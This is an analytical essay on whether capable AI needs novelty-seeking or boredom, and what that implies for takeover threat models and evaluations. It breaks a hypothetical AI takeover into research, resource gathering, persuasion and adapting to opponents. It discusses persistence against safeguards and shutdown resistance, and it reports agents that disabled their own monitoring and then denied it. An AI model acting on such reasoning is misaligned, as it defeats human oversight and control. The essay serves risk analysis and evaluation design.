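In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman (2015) compare the usual way of pursuing a goal to the children's game of hot and cold, in which the seeker keeps going as long as the other players call out "hotter". This fails when a goal is deceptive, and they think nearly all ambitious goals are. One of their examples, retold by kingcnut in *Review Essay*, is the flatworm. Its two matching sides were a useful starting point for human intelligence, but somebody breeding animals for intelligence would have had no reason to keep the flatworm, because it would score no higher on an intelligence test than its ancestors.

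In the debate, Stanley said that the two great creative processes, evolution and civilisation, have no destination. He treats survival as a constraint on evolution rather than an objective, since the first cell had already achieved it. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) likens evolution to a single run of an algorithm that invented all of nature.

He then extended the argument to AI. Prolific creativity most distinguishes human intelligence, he argued, so a superintelligence must have it too. It would form better hypotheses than people do, but it would still have to test them, because nobody can foresee which discoveries will lead to which until they are very close. It would therefore see that setting distant goals was futile, and would explore what it found interesting instead.

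Shapira asked about a superintelligence that became interested in going to Pluto and enslaved humanity to get there. Stanley answered that it would have many other interests and would have to sacrifice too much of them to do something so extreme. He also rejected instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would pursue the same means, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation.

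Stanley thinks open-endedness is dangerous in its own way, and that people who worry only about goal-directed AI are preparing for the wrong danger. He said this risk was a big reason he wasn't working on AI at the time. He has since returned to the field, and Lila Sciences' *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026) describes the group he has built there since 2025 to help create "scientific superintelligence". Jeff Clune, one of the inventors of MAP-Elites, also warns in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that open-ended algorithms pose unique risks because they are creative.

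The argument shows why an agent with an ambitious goal should explore, but it doesn't show that the agent would give up the goal. It could explore to help achieve the goal, just as a drug company funds basic biology research to help find a cure.

The point about extreme acts is weaker still. Energy, computing power and staying in operation help with almost any interest, so having more interests gives an AI more reasons to want them. One example in the debate was a superintelligence that wanted half of all available resources for an enormous particle accelerator. The AI would consider that a moderate share, but it could be a disaster for people if their welfare wasn't among the AI's interests.

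### Building a computer in 1844

Stanley and Shapira discussed their disagreement using a hypothetical attempt to build a computer in 1844, about a century before ENIAC, the first general-purpose programmable electronic computer. Stanley thinks a direct attempt would have failed because it would have missed the vacuum tube. ENIAC contained over 18,000 vacuum tubes, but people developed them while investigating electricity, and kingcnut notes that they were first used to detect radio signals. Stanley and Lehman say, in a passage quoted by High Scalability's *How Do We Explain the Unreasonable Effectiveness of IT?*, that Charles Babbage, who wanted to build a computer in the 1820s, would never have devoted his life to improving vacuum tubes.

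Shapira replied that this only shows a lack of foresight. He thinks a superintelligence in the early 1800s could have skipped the vacuum tube and built a modern electronic computer on its first try.

Shapira has a point, because a planner in 1844 could have got some way towards a computer by working backwards. A computer needs a large number of switches that can operate one another, and telegraph engineers already had such a switch, the relay, in which an electromagnet opens or closes a second circuit. Konrad Zuse built a programmable computer from a couple of thousand relays in 1941, so vacuum tubes were not the only route, though his machine was much slower than ENIAC. The main thing missing in 1844 was the idea that switches can carry out logic, and a good enough reasoner could have found that without an experiment.

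A modern electronic computer would have been much harder. Nobody in 1844 knew about electrons, and thinking about computers wouldn't have revealed how electricity behaves in a vacuum or a crystal. The parts also had to be reliable. According to kingcnut, a tube failure stopped ENIAC roughly every two days. ENIAC had 18,000 tubes, so each one failed about once a century on average. If the tubes had lasted a year on average, the machine would have stopped about every half-hour. To make parts that good, engineers have to build some, run them and find out why they fail.

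Foresight can still save a great deal of time without removing the need for experiments. Suppose an invention takes ten steps, and at each step the planner keeps guessing what will work until an experiment confirms it:

| Chance that each guess is right | Experiments needed on average | Chance of getting all ten steps right first time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 1 in 10 million |
| 50% | 20 | 1 in 1,024 |
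| 90% | 11 | 35% |
| 99% | 10 | 90% |

Shapira's claim requires the planner to be right almost every time. But an AI competing with people doesn't have to succeed on its first try. It could win if it needed 11 experiments and people needed 50.

In the table, each experiment is assumed to show whether the planner is on the right track, which Stanley denies. A radio receiver doesn't look like progress towards a computer. However, somebody who wanted a computer, and knew that it needed fast switches, would probably have seen the use of a vacuum tube sooner than a radio engineer did. A goal can therefore help people recognise what other people's inventions are good for, even if it might not help anyone invent the tube. An AI today would start with a vast collection of existing inventions.

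### Modest and ambitious goals

Stanley and Lehman's objection to goals applies to ambitious ones, "those whose achievement is anything but certain", such as curing cancer. They think planning works well for modest goals, such as raising a factory's efficiency by 5% or producing version 3.0 of a program. In the passages that High Scalability quotes, they add building a house from a blueprint and cooking from a recipe.

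The moon landing looks like a counterexample. Palladium's *The Political Machine Behind the Apollo Program* (2020) says that a landing was impossible when President Kennedy announced the goal in 1961, yet NASA achieved it by the end of the decade. NASA even planned its stepping stones. History News Network describes how the agency used the Gemini flights, which never went more than 800 miles from Earth, to prepare for Apollo.

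Kingcnut replies that by the 1960s, engineers could break much of the journey to the moon into problems they knew how to approach. They couldn't have done so in 1865, when Jules Verne imagined firing people at the moon from a cannon. This is a reasonable answer, but it could make Stanley's claim true by definition, because no success can count against him if a goal counts as modest whenever somebody reaches it by planning.

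To avoid this, we have to classify a goal before anyone reaches it. It helps to ask whether people already know the steps, whether feedback would show that a step had worked, and whether the target stays the same. Apollo does fairly well on all three questions, although its success was far from certain. The answers can change over time. High Scalability credits the Wright brothers with recognising that earlier inventions had left flight only one stepping stone away.

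The Navier–Stokes problem is harder for Stanley to explain. Nobody knew the steps to a solution, but the agents found one by aiming at it. However, they could draw on a century of other people's mathematics, and a computer could check the final proof. Even David D'Ambrosio, a researcher on Stanley's team at Lila, says that "having a grounded goal helps you focus the research".

### Can an agent with one goal be open-ended?

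Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, agree with Stanley that a superintelligence must be open-ended. But they define the term by what a system produces, without mentioning its motives. An observer watches a series of outputs, such as aircraft designs, and tries to predict later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting output T after seeing the first t outputs, and E for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if its outputs are both:

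- **Novel.** There is always a less predictable output further ahead. For every T after t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnable.** Seeing more of the series always improves the prediction. If t′ is later than t but earlier than T, then E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Someone who has seen only biplanes could hardly predict a jet, but could predict it better after seeing the aircraft that came in between. Whether this series of designs is open-ended depends on the observer. A mouse couldn't learn from any of them, and an alien with vast knowledge of engineering might find none of them new. The noisy television from earlier isn't open-ended. Plain static soon stops being novel, and if somebody keeps switching to unrelated kinds of noise, earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

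Hughes and colleagues give AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as an example of an open-ended system. As it trained, it kept finding strategies that surprised expert players, and people could improve by studying them. DeepMind trained it to win at Go, so by this definition a system can be open-ended while pursuing a single fixed goal. However, they call AlphaGo narrow and say that its kind of self-play can't by itself produce new science that combines several fields.

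In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object that a system could produce novel and learnable things forever without getting better at anything. The island agent that drew a new figure every hour may have come close to this. They measure how much information an agent needs to reach a given level of reward, and call an environment open-ended if an agent can keep raising its reward in a way that requires a steady supply of new, useful information. The two levers from earlier don't qualify, because one bit of information is enough to identify the better one.

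Zhu and Van Roy's example of an environment that does qualify is like a kitchen with endless unknown ingredients. Each ingredient changes the value of a dish by some amount, but the average change is −1 and only about 16% of the ingredients help. An agent that knows nothing about them should leave them all out. If it tested 100 ingredients accurately and kept the good ones, it could expect to gain about 8.3 per dish, and with 1,000 about 83. They prove that a modified form of posterior sampling can keep learning in this environment at the required rate. There is always more for the method to discover, and it needs no goal beyond the reward.

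A takeover may not need this endless kind of discovery. In Zhu and Van Roy's terms, reaching any fixed level of reward takes a fixed amount of information, and gaining power seems more like reaching a fixed level than like improving a dish forever. If so, an AI would only need to learn enough to win. Keeping power could require continued discovery, but only if someone could still challenge the AI.

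### How much discovery each part would need

The same three questions can be asked about the main parts of a takeover. The answers here are rough judgements, not measurements:

| Part of a takeover | Do people already know the steps? | Does feedback show whether a step worked? | Does the target move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Often not, for new technology | Quickly for proofs and much software, slowly for medicine and machines | Nature's laws don't, but rivals' technology does |
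| Gathering resources | Mostly | Usually, since money is easy to count | Somewhat, as markets change |
| Persuasion | Mostly | Quickly for a reply, slowly for loyalty | Yes, as people become wary |
| Adapting to opponents | Partly | Often not, since opponents hide things | Yes, deliberately |

**Research** is where Stanley's argument is strongest. The Lila profile describes an intern, Thomas Sheppard, at a company that made industrial diamonds. The company's procedure was to throw away batches that looked poor, but Sheppard kept studying a strange one, and it turned out to be exactly what the company needed. A lab that judged every sample by its current quality score would have missed it. (A lab pursuing a goal could also keep its odd samples, since storing them costs little.)

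Waiting for experiments also limits how much an AI gains from thinking faster. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes a powerful AI that could run as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the response time of the physical world might hold it back. Suppose a project takes people 100 rounds, each with a day of thinking and a day in the laboratory, or 200 days in total. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast still needs 101 days. If it also chooses experiments well enough to need only half the rounds, it finishes in about 50 days. Running experiments in parallel can save more time, but only if they don't depend on each other's results.

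Some problems appear only when people use a technology in the world. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* gives the example of Waymo's self-driving cars, which kept honking at one another in a crowded parking lot at night. An accurate simulation can replace some trials, but its designers have to know what to put in it. So an AI that needed a new kind of weapon or robot would probably have to experiment for some time. Its opponents would have the same difficulty developing new defences.

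**Gathering resources** needs much less discovery. People have written at length about how to trade, start companies, raise money and commit fraud. An AI can also check its progress at any time by looking at its bank balance, although a rising balance can be misleading. Theft might raise it faster than honest work but then set off an investigation that ends the project. To avoid that, the AI has to predict what investigators would do, and a taste for novelty wouldn't help much.

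**Persuasion** also has a long written record, which language models learn from. An AI can tell quickly whether someone has answered a message or sent money. It is harder to tell whether that person will stay loyal, because someone who seems to agree might be reporting the conversation to the police. People also learn to recognise a trick once it becomes common, but spammers respond by changing their messages, which rarely takes a major discovery.

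**Adapting to opponents** is the hardest part to judge. Hughes and colleagues point out that when several agents learn at once, the best strategy for each keeps changing, potentially without end. AI systems have reached or passed human level in Go, StarCraft and Stratego, partly by practising against themselves. But those games have fixed rules, and a system can play them millions of times. An AI can't rehearse a real-world takeover this way, and its opponents could change the rules by shutting down the data centres it runs on. It also might not get a second attempt if a failed one exposed it.

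A surprise could ruin a takeover that had been going to plan, so the AI couldn't safely stop exploring. It would need less ingenuity if its advantage were large enough for familiar tactics to work.

### Ordinary work at a larger scale

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems with roughly human skills could overpower humanity if there were about as many of them as there are people. He compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the Internet. They would be a serious threat, he says, even if none of them was a genius.

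According to *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, the servers that developers had used to train a human-level AI could then run up to hundreds of millions of copies of it for a year. A hundred million copies working at human speed without breaks would do as much as about 440 million people working full-time for that year. The analysis finds a takeover plausible but unlikely to depend on having so many copies.

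Running many copies of an AI wouldn't make every step of a takeover routine. Nobody has ever taken over the whole world, so there is no complete example to follow, even if each part is familiar. The copies would also depend on power stations and chip factories that people run. Replacing those workers could require better robots, and developing those robots would take physical experiments, however many copies worked on the problem.

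But the AI wouldn't have to make all of those discoveries itself. Companies have commercial reasons to build robots and automate factories, and Lila is already building laboratories for AI to run. Each success would leave an AI with fewer discoveries to make before it could do without people. Takeover could therefore become a less ambitious goal over time, and an AI that didn't get bored might find it easy to wait.

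## What follows for threat models built on goal-directed agents?

An AI that waits for its chance to take over needs some reason to want power. In the standard threat models, it wants power because power helps with almost any goal, not because of boredom or curiosity.

### What the standard arguments assume

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He predicted that advanced AIs of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals from changing. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), he explains that he calls these tendencies "drives" because, like animal drives, they operate unless something counteracts them.

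These drives are still very different from boredom, because each one depends on a goal. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) states them as conditionals: if an AI's goal is to play good chess, and more resources would help it play better, it should try to get more resources.

Exploration has the same role in the argument. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro lists four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. By creativity he means looking for new ways to achieve the AI's existing goals.

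The same talk describes a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival. It attacked the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. Evolution had given it an urge to chase off rivals, but its ancestors had never encountered shiny bumpers. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to look for weaknesses like this in itself and remove them, even before any situation exposes them. A fixed taste for novelty would be such a weakness whenever it did the AI more harm than good.

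In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom objects to calling these tendencies "drives" because the word suggests a psychological tug that willpower might resist. He points out that nobody says people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, even though doing so is useful. His own argument combines instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

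According to Bostrom, a superintelligence need not share human values such as scientific curiosity. It would want information that could improve its decisions, but it might prefer to know less if learning more took too many resources. He gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a more detailed argument about AI systems with three properties:

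- **Advanced capability.** They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering, strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Those models are good enough to predict what gaining power over people would achieve.

The argument has six premises: (1) by 2070, people will be able to build such systems; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use; (4) some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and cause great damage; (5) this power-seeking will grow until humanity is permanently disempowered; and (6) that disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance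 that all six are true at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in 2022.

This argument requires fewer assumptions about motives than the paperclip story. The AI's objectives don't have to be simple, long-term or constant, and it doesn't have to plan all the time.

*Investigating the Role of Agency in AI X-Risk* uses Dmitri Gallow's distinction between the idea that power would be useful for many goals and the idea that superintelligent agents will actually pursue it. The usefulness of power doesn't depend on anyone's drives. But drives could matter for whether an agent can gain power, since an agent that kept getting stuck might be unable to.

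The table shows how the main premises fare under each meaning of "boredom".

| Premise | Does it mention human-like drives? | If competence requires the feeling of boredom | If it requires a built-in preference for novelty | If it requires only some way to end fruitless repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence can go with almost any final goal | Bostrom says curiosity is optional | Holds, since a feeling is not a goal | Needs an exception, since every capable AI would also value novelty | Holds |
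| Power is useful for many goals | No | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Capable agents will pursue power | No | Holds | Holds, though the taste for novelty may compete with other goals | Holds |
| AIs can have advanced capability | No | Fails for AIs without feelings | Fails for AIs without the preference | Holds if the AI has such a mechanism |
| AIs can plan and understand the value of power | No | Holds | Holds | Holds |

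A need for human-like drives would mainly affect the premise that AI will reach advanced capability, and developers could restore that premise by building in the missing drives. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that advanced capability requires a preference for novelty, and a 20% chance that, if it does, nobody will manage to supply it. The chance that the premise fails for this reason is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. If nothing else changed, a 10% estimate of the overall risk would fall only to 9.4%.

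### Do AI systems want anything?

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2025) challenges a more basic assumption, that AIs will act on goals of their own. He argues that people expect this because every intelligence they know evolved. Evolution selected whole organisms for survival and reproduction, so self-preservation underlies everything an animal does. Developers adjust an AI's connections to make it better at tasks, and its own survival isn't part of the training objective. Drexler thinks the default result is "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role.

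He also points out that instrumental convergence applies only to systems that act on final goals, not to systems that merely reason about them. Still, he accepts that some AIs could come to pursue goals by themselves, through reinforcement learning, imitation of the people in their training data, or commercial pressure. He calls this "contingent agency" and considers it easier to deal with than an animal's drives because developers can change the conditions that produce it.

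In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry cites Drexler and adds that AI systems will sit idle forever if nobody asks them anything. The agents on the simulated island are a partial counterexample. They needed an automatic message to keep going, but it gave them no task, and they found plenty to do.

Nate Soares comes close to the opposite view in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He says an AI "wants" an outcome in a behavioural sense if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. If a blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to talk about its goals, whatever was going on inside it, though they wouldn't for an ordinary blender full of apples.

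Long projects in the real world keep running into surprises, so Soares thinks an AI able to finish them must keep returning to its target. On this view, a strong taste for novelty could be a handicap, because an AI that wandered off after every "new shiny thing" would fail. Soares thinks the details of human emotion probably won't appear in such an AI. He also warns that its target may differ from the one its developers intended, and that it may treat their attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle.

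In the comments under *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that the post conflates two meanings of "want". A model that suggests good ways to get X when asked, and adjusts its advice as obstacles come up, meets Soares's definition, but its user can change what it "wants" by changing the prompt. Arguments about takeover depend on wants that people can't control or test so easily.

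Another commenter, quoting Soares, replied that reality is too large and chaotic for anyone to write a full plan in advance. A biologist can't list every experiment before seeing the first result. But this doesn't answer Christiano's objection, because a user can ask for the best next step each time something happens.

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro predicted that a chess robot would resist being switched off unless its designers were very careful. A commenter on Soares's post pointed out that existing chess programs plan many moves ahead but do nothing if somebody flips the board over. Carlsmith's distinction between planning and strategic awareness explains how both could be right. DeepMind's AlphaGo plans in Carlsmith's sense but lacks strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the Go board. A program can't resist a danger it has no way of representing. Omohundro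 was talking about much more powerful systems, which would understand what being switched off meant.

Drexler and Soares therefore disagree less than you might expect from their titles. Both accept that training and design could produce an AI that pursues goals persistently. They disagree about how closely success at long tasks is tied to that persistence. If someone uses a new prompt to change the target halfway through a project, an AI that accepts the change is much less worrying for safety than one that works around it, even if both had been equally persistent until then.

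### If capable AIs need a taste for novelty

If an AI must value novelty for its own sake to do open-ended work, the single-minded paperclip maximiser becomes less likely, because any AI able to take over would care about variety as well as paperclips.

The AI would probably keep caring about novelty, too. Bostrom expects agents to protect their final goals, because an AI whose goals change will stop working towards its present ones. A developer who wanted the taste for novelty to fade after training might have to remove it before the AI could interfere.

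Open-ended systems also have their own hazards. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish between what designers hope for, what a search rewards, and what the resulting agents try to get. In ordinary training, designers nearly always reward what they hope for directly, such as accuracy in a classifier. In an open-ended search, the reward is often a guess about what will eventually lead to something good. Evolution, for example, rewarded survival and reproduction but produced intelligent animals that use birth control to avoid reproducing.

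Ecoffet and colleagues don't think such a gap is always bad. They argue that nearly everything of moral worth in human life, including justice and love, comes from people pursuing more than reproduction. Designers of an open-ended AI might even want it to outgrow its original rewards. But they would then have much less control over what it came to value, and people might not like its new values.

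*Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) emphasises how hard such a system would be to predict. It adopts the definition from Hughes and colleagues, under which an open-ended system will always go on to produce a less predictable output. Someone who starts an open-ended system for scientific discovery therefore can't foresee all its later discoveries, which might include a recipe for a dangerous virus. Tests of the system's goals also go out of date as it changes.

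An unpredictable system isn't necessarily unsafe. Nobody can foresee which theorems a proof-searching program will find in ten years, but if it can output only checked proofs, it won't order chemicals. Under the definition, observers also predict better after seeing more outputs, so people who keep monitoring a system have an advantage over those who test it once. But monitoring takes time. Sheth and colleagues argue that designers can't have speed, novelty and safety at once, and that drug discovery, for instance, may have to go more slowly to stay safe.

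A bored AI might also do harm to relieve its boredom, as the philosopher Andreas Elpidorou suggests in Scientific American's *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?*. He thinks boredom functions as an alarm that a situation is unsatisfactory and a push to do something else. He argues that autonomous learners need this function because they could otherwise learn the same fact over and over. But bored people have set forests on fire and stolen a tank, so he worries about what bored machines might do. He suggests that people who confined a superintelligence would also have to keep it entertained.

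The argument is weak where it moves from the function of boredom to the harm. A push to leave a situation doesn't determine what an agent does next. A program that drops a search after twenty failures has the alarm and the push, but no tendency to set fires. The comparison with people is more plausible for language models, which learn from descriptions of what bored people do, although some of the island agents just went idle.

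Confinement is a better reason for concern, because an AI that valued new experiences for their own sake would have a motive to leave a closed system even after finishing its work there.

### If learned strategies are enough

If an AI can learn or calculate when to explore, the reassurance fails, and none of the premises in the table needs an exception. An AI with one fixed goal could explore for as long as that helped and then stop.

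Such an AI might also look harmless. If it did little when left without a task, as GPT-5.5 did on the island, an observer could conclude that it lacked initiative, but it might explore tirelessly once it had a goal.

Developers have good commercial reasons to build AIs that pursue goals over long periods. A later review of Soares's post describes two reactions to language models not seeming to do this by themselves. People who feared a takeover were relieved, while people who wanted an AI that could found and run a company saw a problem to fix, and fixing it would remove the reason for that relief.

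The review lists three possible ways to avoid disaster. An AI might value integrity above its other goals. Its developers might design its goals so that turning against people never looked attractive to it. Or they might keep people involved instead of building fully autonomous agents. None of these depends on the AI being unable to explore.

### When an agent doesn't know when to stop

An agent that never tires of a goal can also cause trouble by pursuing it for too long. Bostrom describes an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. It makes them, counts them, and checks again in case it was wrong. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if the AI gives up nothing to get resources and has nothing better to do, it will keep checking and acquiring resources to do so.

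A small penalty for each check would stop the AI from checking its count indefinitely. Suppose that after the first count there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a mistake, and that each further check cuts the remaining chance to a tenth. The next three checks lower it by 0.0009, 0.00009 and 0.000009. If the penalty for each check is 0.00001 times the penalty for failing, the AI should check twice more and then stop. This requires the AI to count its use of resources as a penalty, but doesn't require it to get bored.

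Persistence is also a problem for security. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts to get around it, and each attempt is independent. An agent that gives up after five attempts has about a 5% chance of getting through. After 100 attempts the chance is 63%, and after 300 it is 95%.

Boredom may not make an agent safer, even if it stops the agent from repeating an attempt. Attempts are rarely independent, so an agent that repeats one method against an effective barrier may never get through. A bored agent might try a different method, which could be more dangerous. It might also lose interest in the rules it had been told to follow.

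In October 2026, OpenAI said that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). An agent could do something like this just by being too persistent, so it can endanger the systems meant to control it without wanting power.

### If something outside the model supplies the variety

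A model that gets stuck by itself may not get stuck as part of a larger system. The software around it can keep an archive of failed approaches, run many copies with different instructions, or ask a person for a new idea. Carlsmith allows for this, since an AI system with advanced capability can consist of many smaller systems, and a planner can be made of parts that don't plan.

Commenters on Soares's post made a similar point about wanting. One suggested that the language model alone might just answer questions, while the model and its scaffold together pursue a goal and remove obstacles. Another compared this to a corporation, which can achieve long-term goals even if the parts doing the work don't want to achieve them.

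Anyone assessing the risk has to examine the whole system, because it can be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. Sheth and colleagues describe agents that don't want to harm anyone but whose incentives push them into a situation where each has to harm others.

Drexler thinks dividing work among models can make AI safer. In his proposal, some models write alternative plans, others help people compare them, others carry out specific tasks with limited authority and resources, and others monitor progress. People decide which plan to follow. Each model could be extremely capable without having to pursue a long-term goal of its own.

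The arrangement is only as safe as the human decisions in it. If plans arrive faster than people can read them, managers may approve whatever the models recommend, and the system will then behave much like a single autonomous agent. Drexler says his proposal reduces some risks and leaves others unaddressed.

If people supply the variety in an AI's work, an AI acting against their wishes would need another source of it. That could be an obstacle for a model that needs a researcher to suggest a new direction every few hours, but it would be a much smaller one if a second copy of the model could make suggestions nearly as good. An evaluator could compare the two by having a person help in some runs and another copy help in the rest.

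### What should evaluators measure?

Evaluators would learn more about what an AI can do by measuring how well it recovers when an approach fails than by looking for signs of boredom. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes short tests of abilities, such as persistence and adaptability, that its authors think underlie success at long tasks. Scores on one simple adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on the programming benchmark SWE-bench, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8.

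These results are preliminary, and a model that is better in general would tend to do well on both kinds of test. But short tests are quick to run, and developers could use them to notice when a model is close to managing long tasks. A good set would include both problems where the right choice is to carry on and problems where it is to switch. Otherwise an agent that always switched early could score well.

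A separate test should measure whether an agent stops when it is supposed to. Suppose an agent needs a file. In one version of the test, the server is down, and in the other, an administrator has refused access.

| Agent | Server is down | Administrator has refused access |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up easily | Stops | Stops |
| Never gives up | Looks for another way | Looks for another way |
| What a developer should want | Looks for another way | Stops and reports the refusal |

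Developers should want an agent that persists or stops depending on the reason for an obstacle, and a single measure of persistence can't identify such an agent. The test has to vary the reason for the obstacle while keeping the difficulty the same.

Evaluators should also run these tests with the best available memory, tools and prompts. OpenAI nearly tripled a model's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings, so testing a model with poor software around it can badly underestimate its abilities. Removing one part at a time would then show what the system depends on. For example, developers can rely on controlling an agent's archive to limit it only if the agent needs the archive to recover from dead ends.

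When a system keeps learning, evaluators need to repeat the tests, because a result from January may be of little use in judging an agent that has since spent six months acquiring new skills.

### Would it help to withhold curiosity?

A developer might hope to keep an AI safe by giving it no curiosity reward. The AI could then have one less reason to take resources for its own projects and be less likely to abandon an assigned task for something more interesting.

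Leaving out curiosity would be a poor way to limit what an AI can do. A language model may pick up curious behaviour from human writing anyway, and any capable agent has a reason to look for information that would help with its goal. Omohundro considers the stronger measure of giving an AI a revulsion to changing its own code. He expects a powerful AI to treat the revulsion as a problem to solve, perhaps by building another program to make the changes. An AI that merely lacks curiosity wouldn't even have a revulsion to work around before investigating whatever seems useful.

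Developers who withhold curiosity from an AI could also make it worse at noticing its own mistakes. An agent that never looked into odd results might miss evidence that it had misunderstood its instructions. Developers could reduce this risk by rewarding the agent for checking unexpected results that are relevant to its task.

Limits on what an agent may do are more promising. They apply whether the agent explores out of curiosity or because it has calculated that exploring will help it reach its goal. Developers can restrict its budget, running time and access to other systems, and require it to get permission before exceeding those limits. An agent might try to get around these limits too, which is why the refusal test matters.
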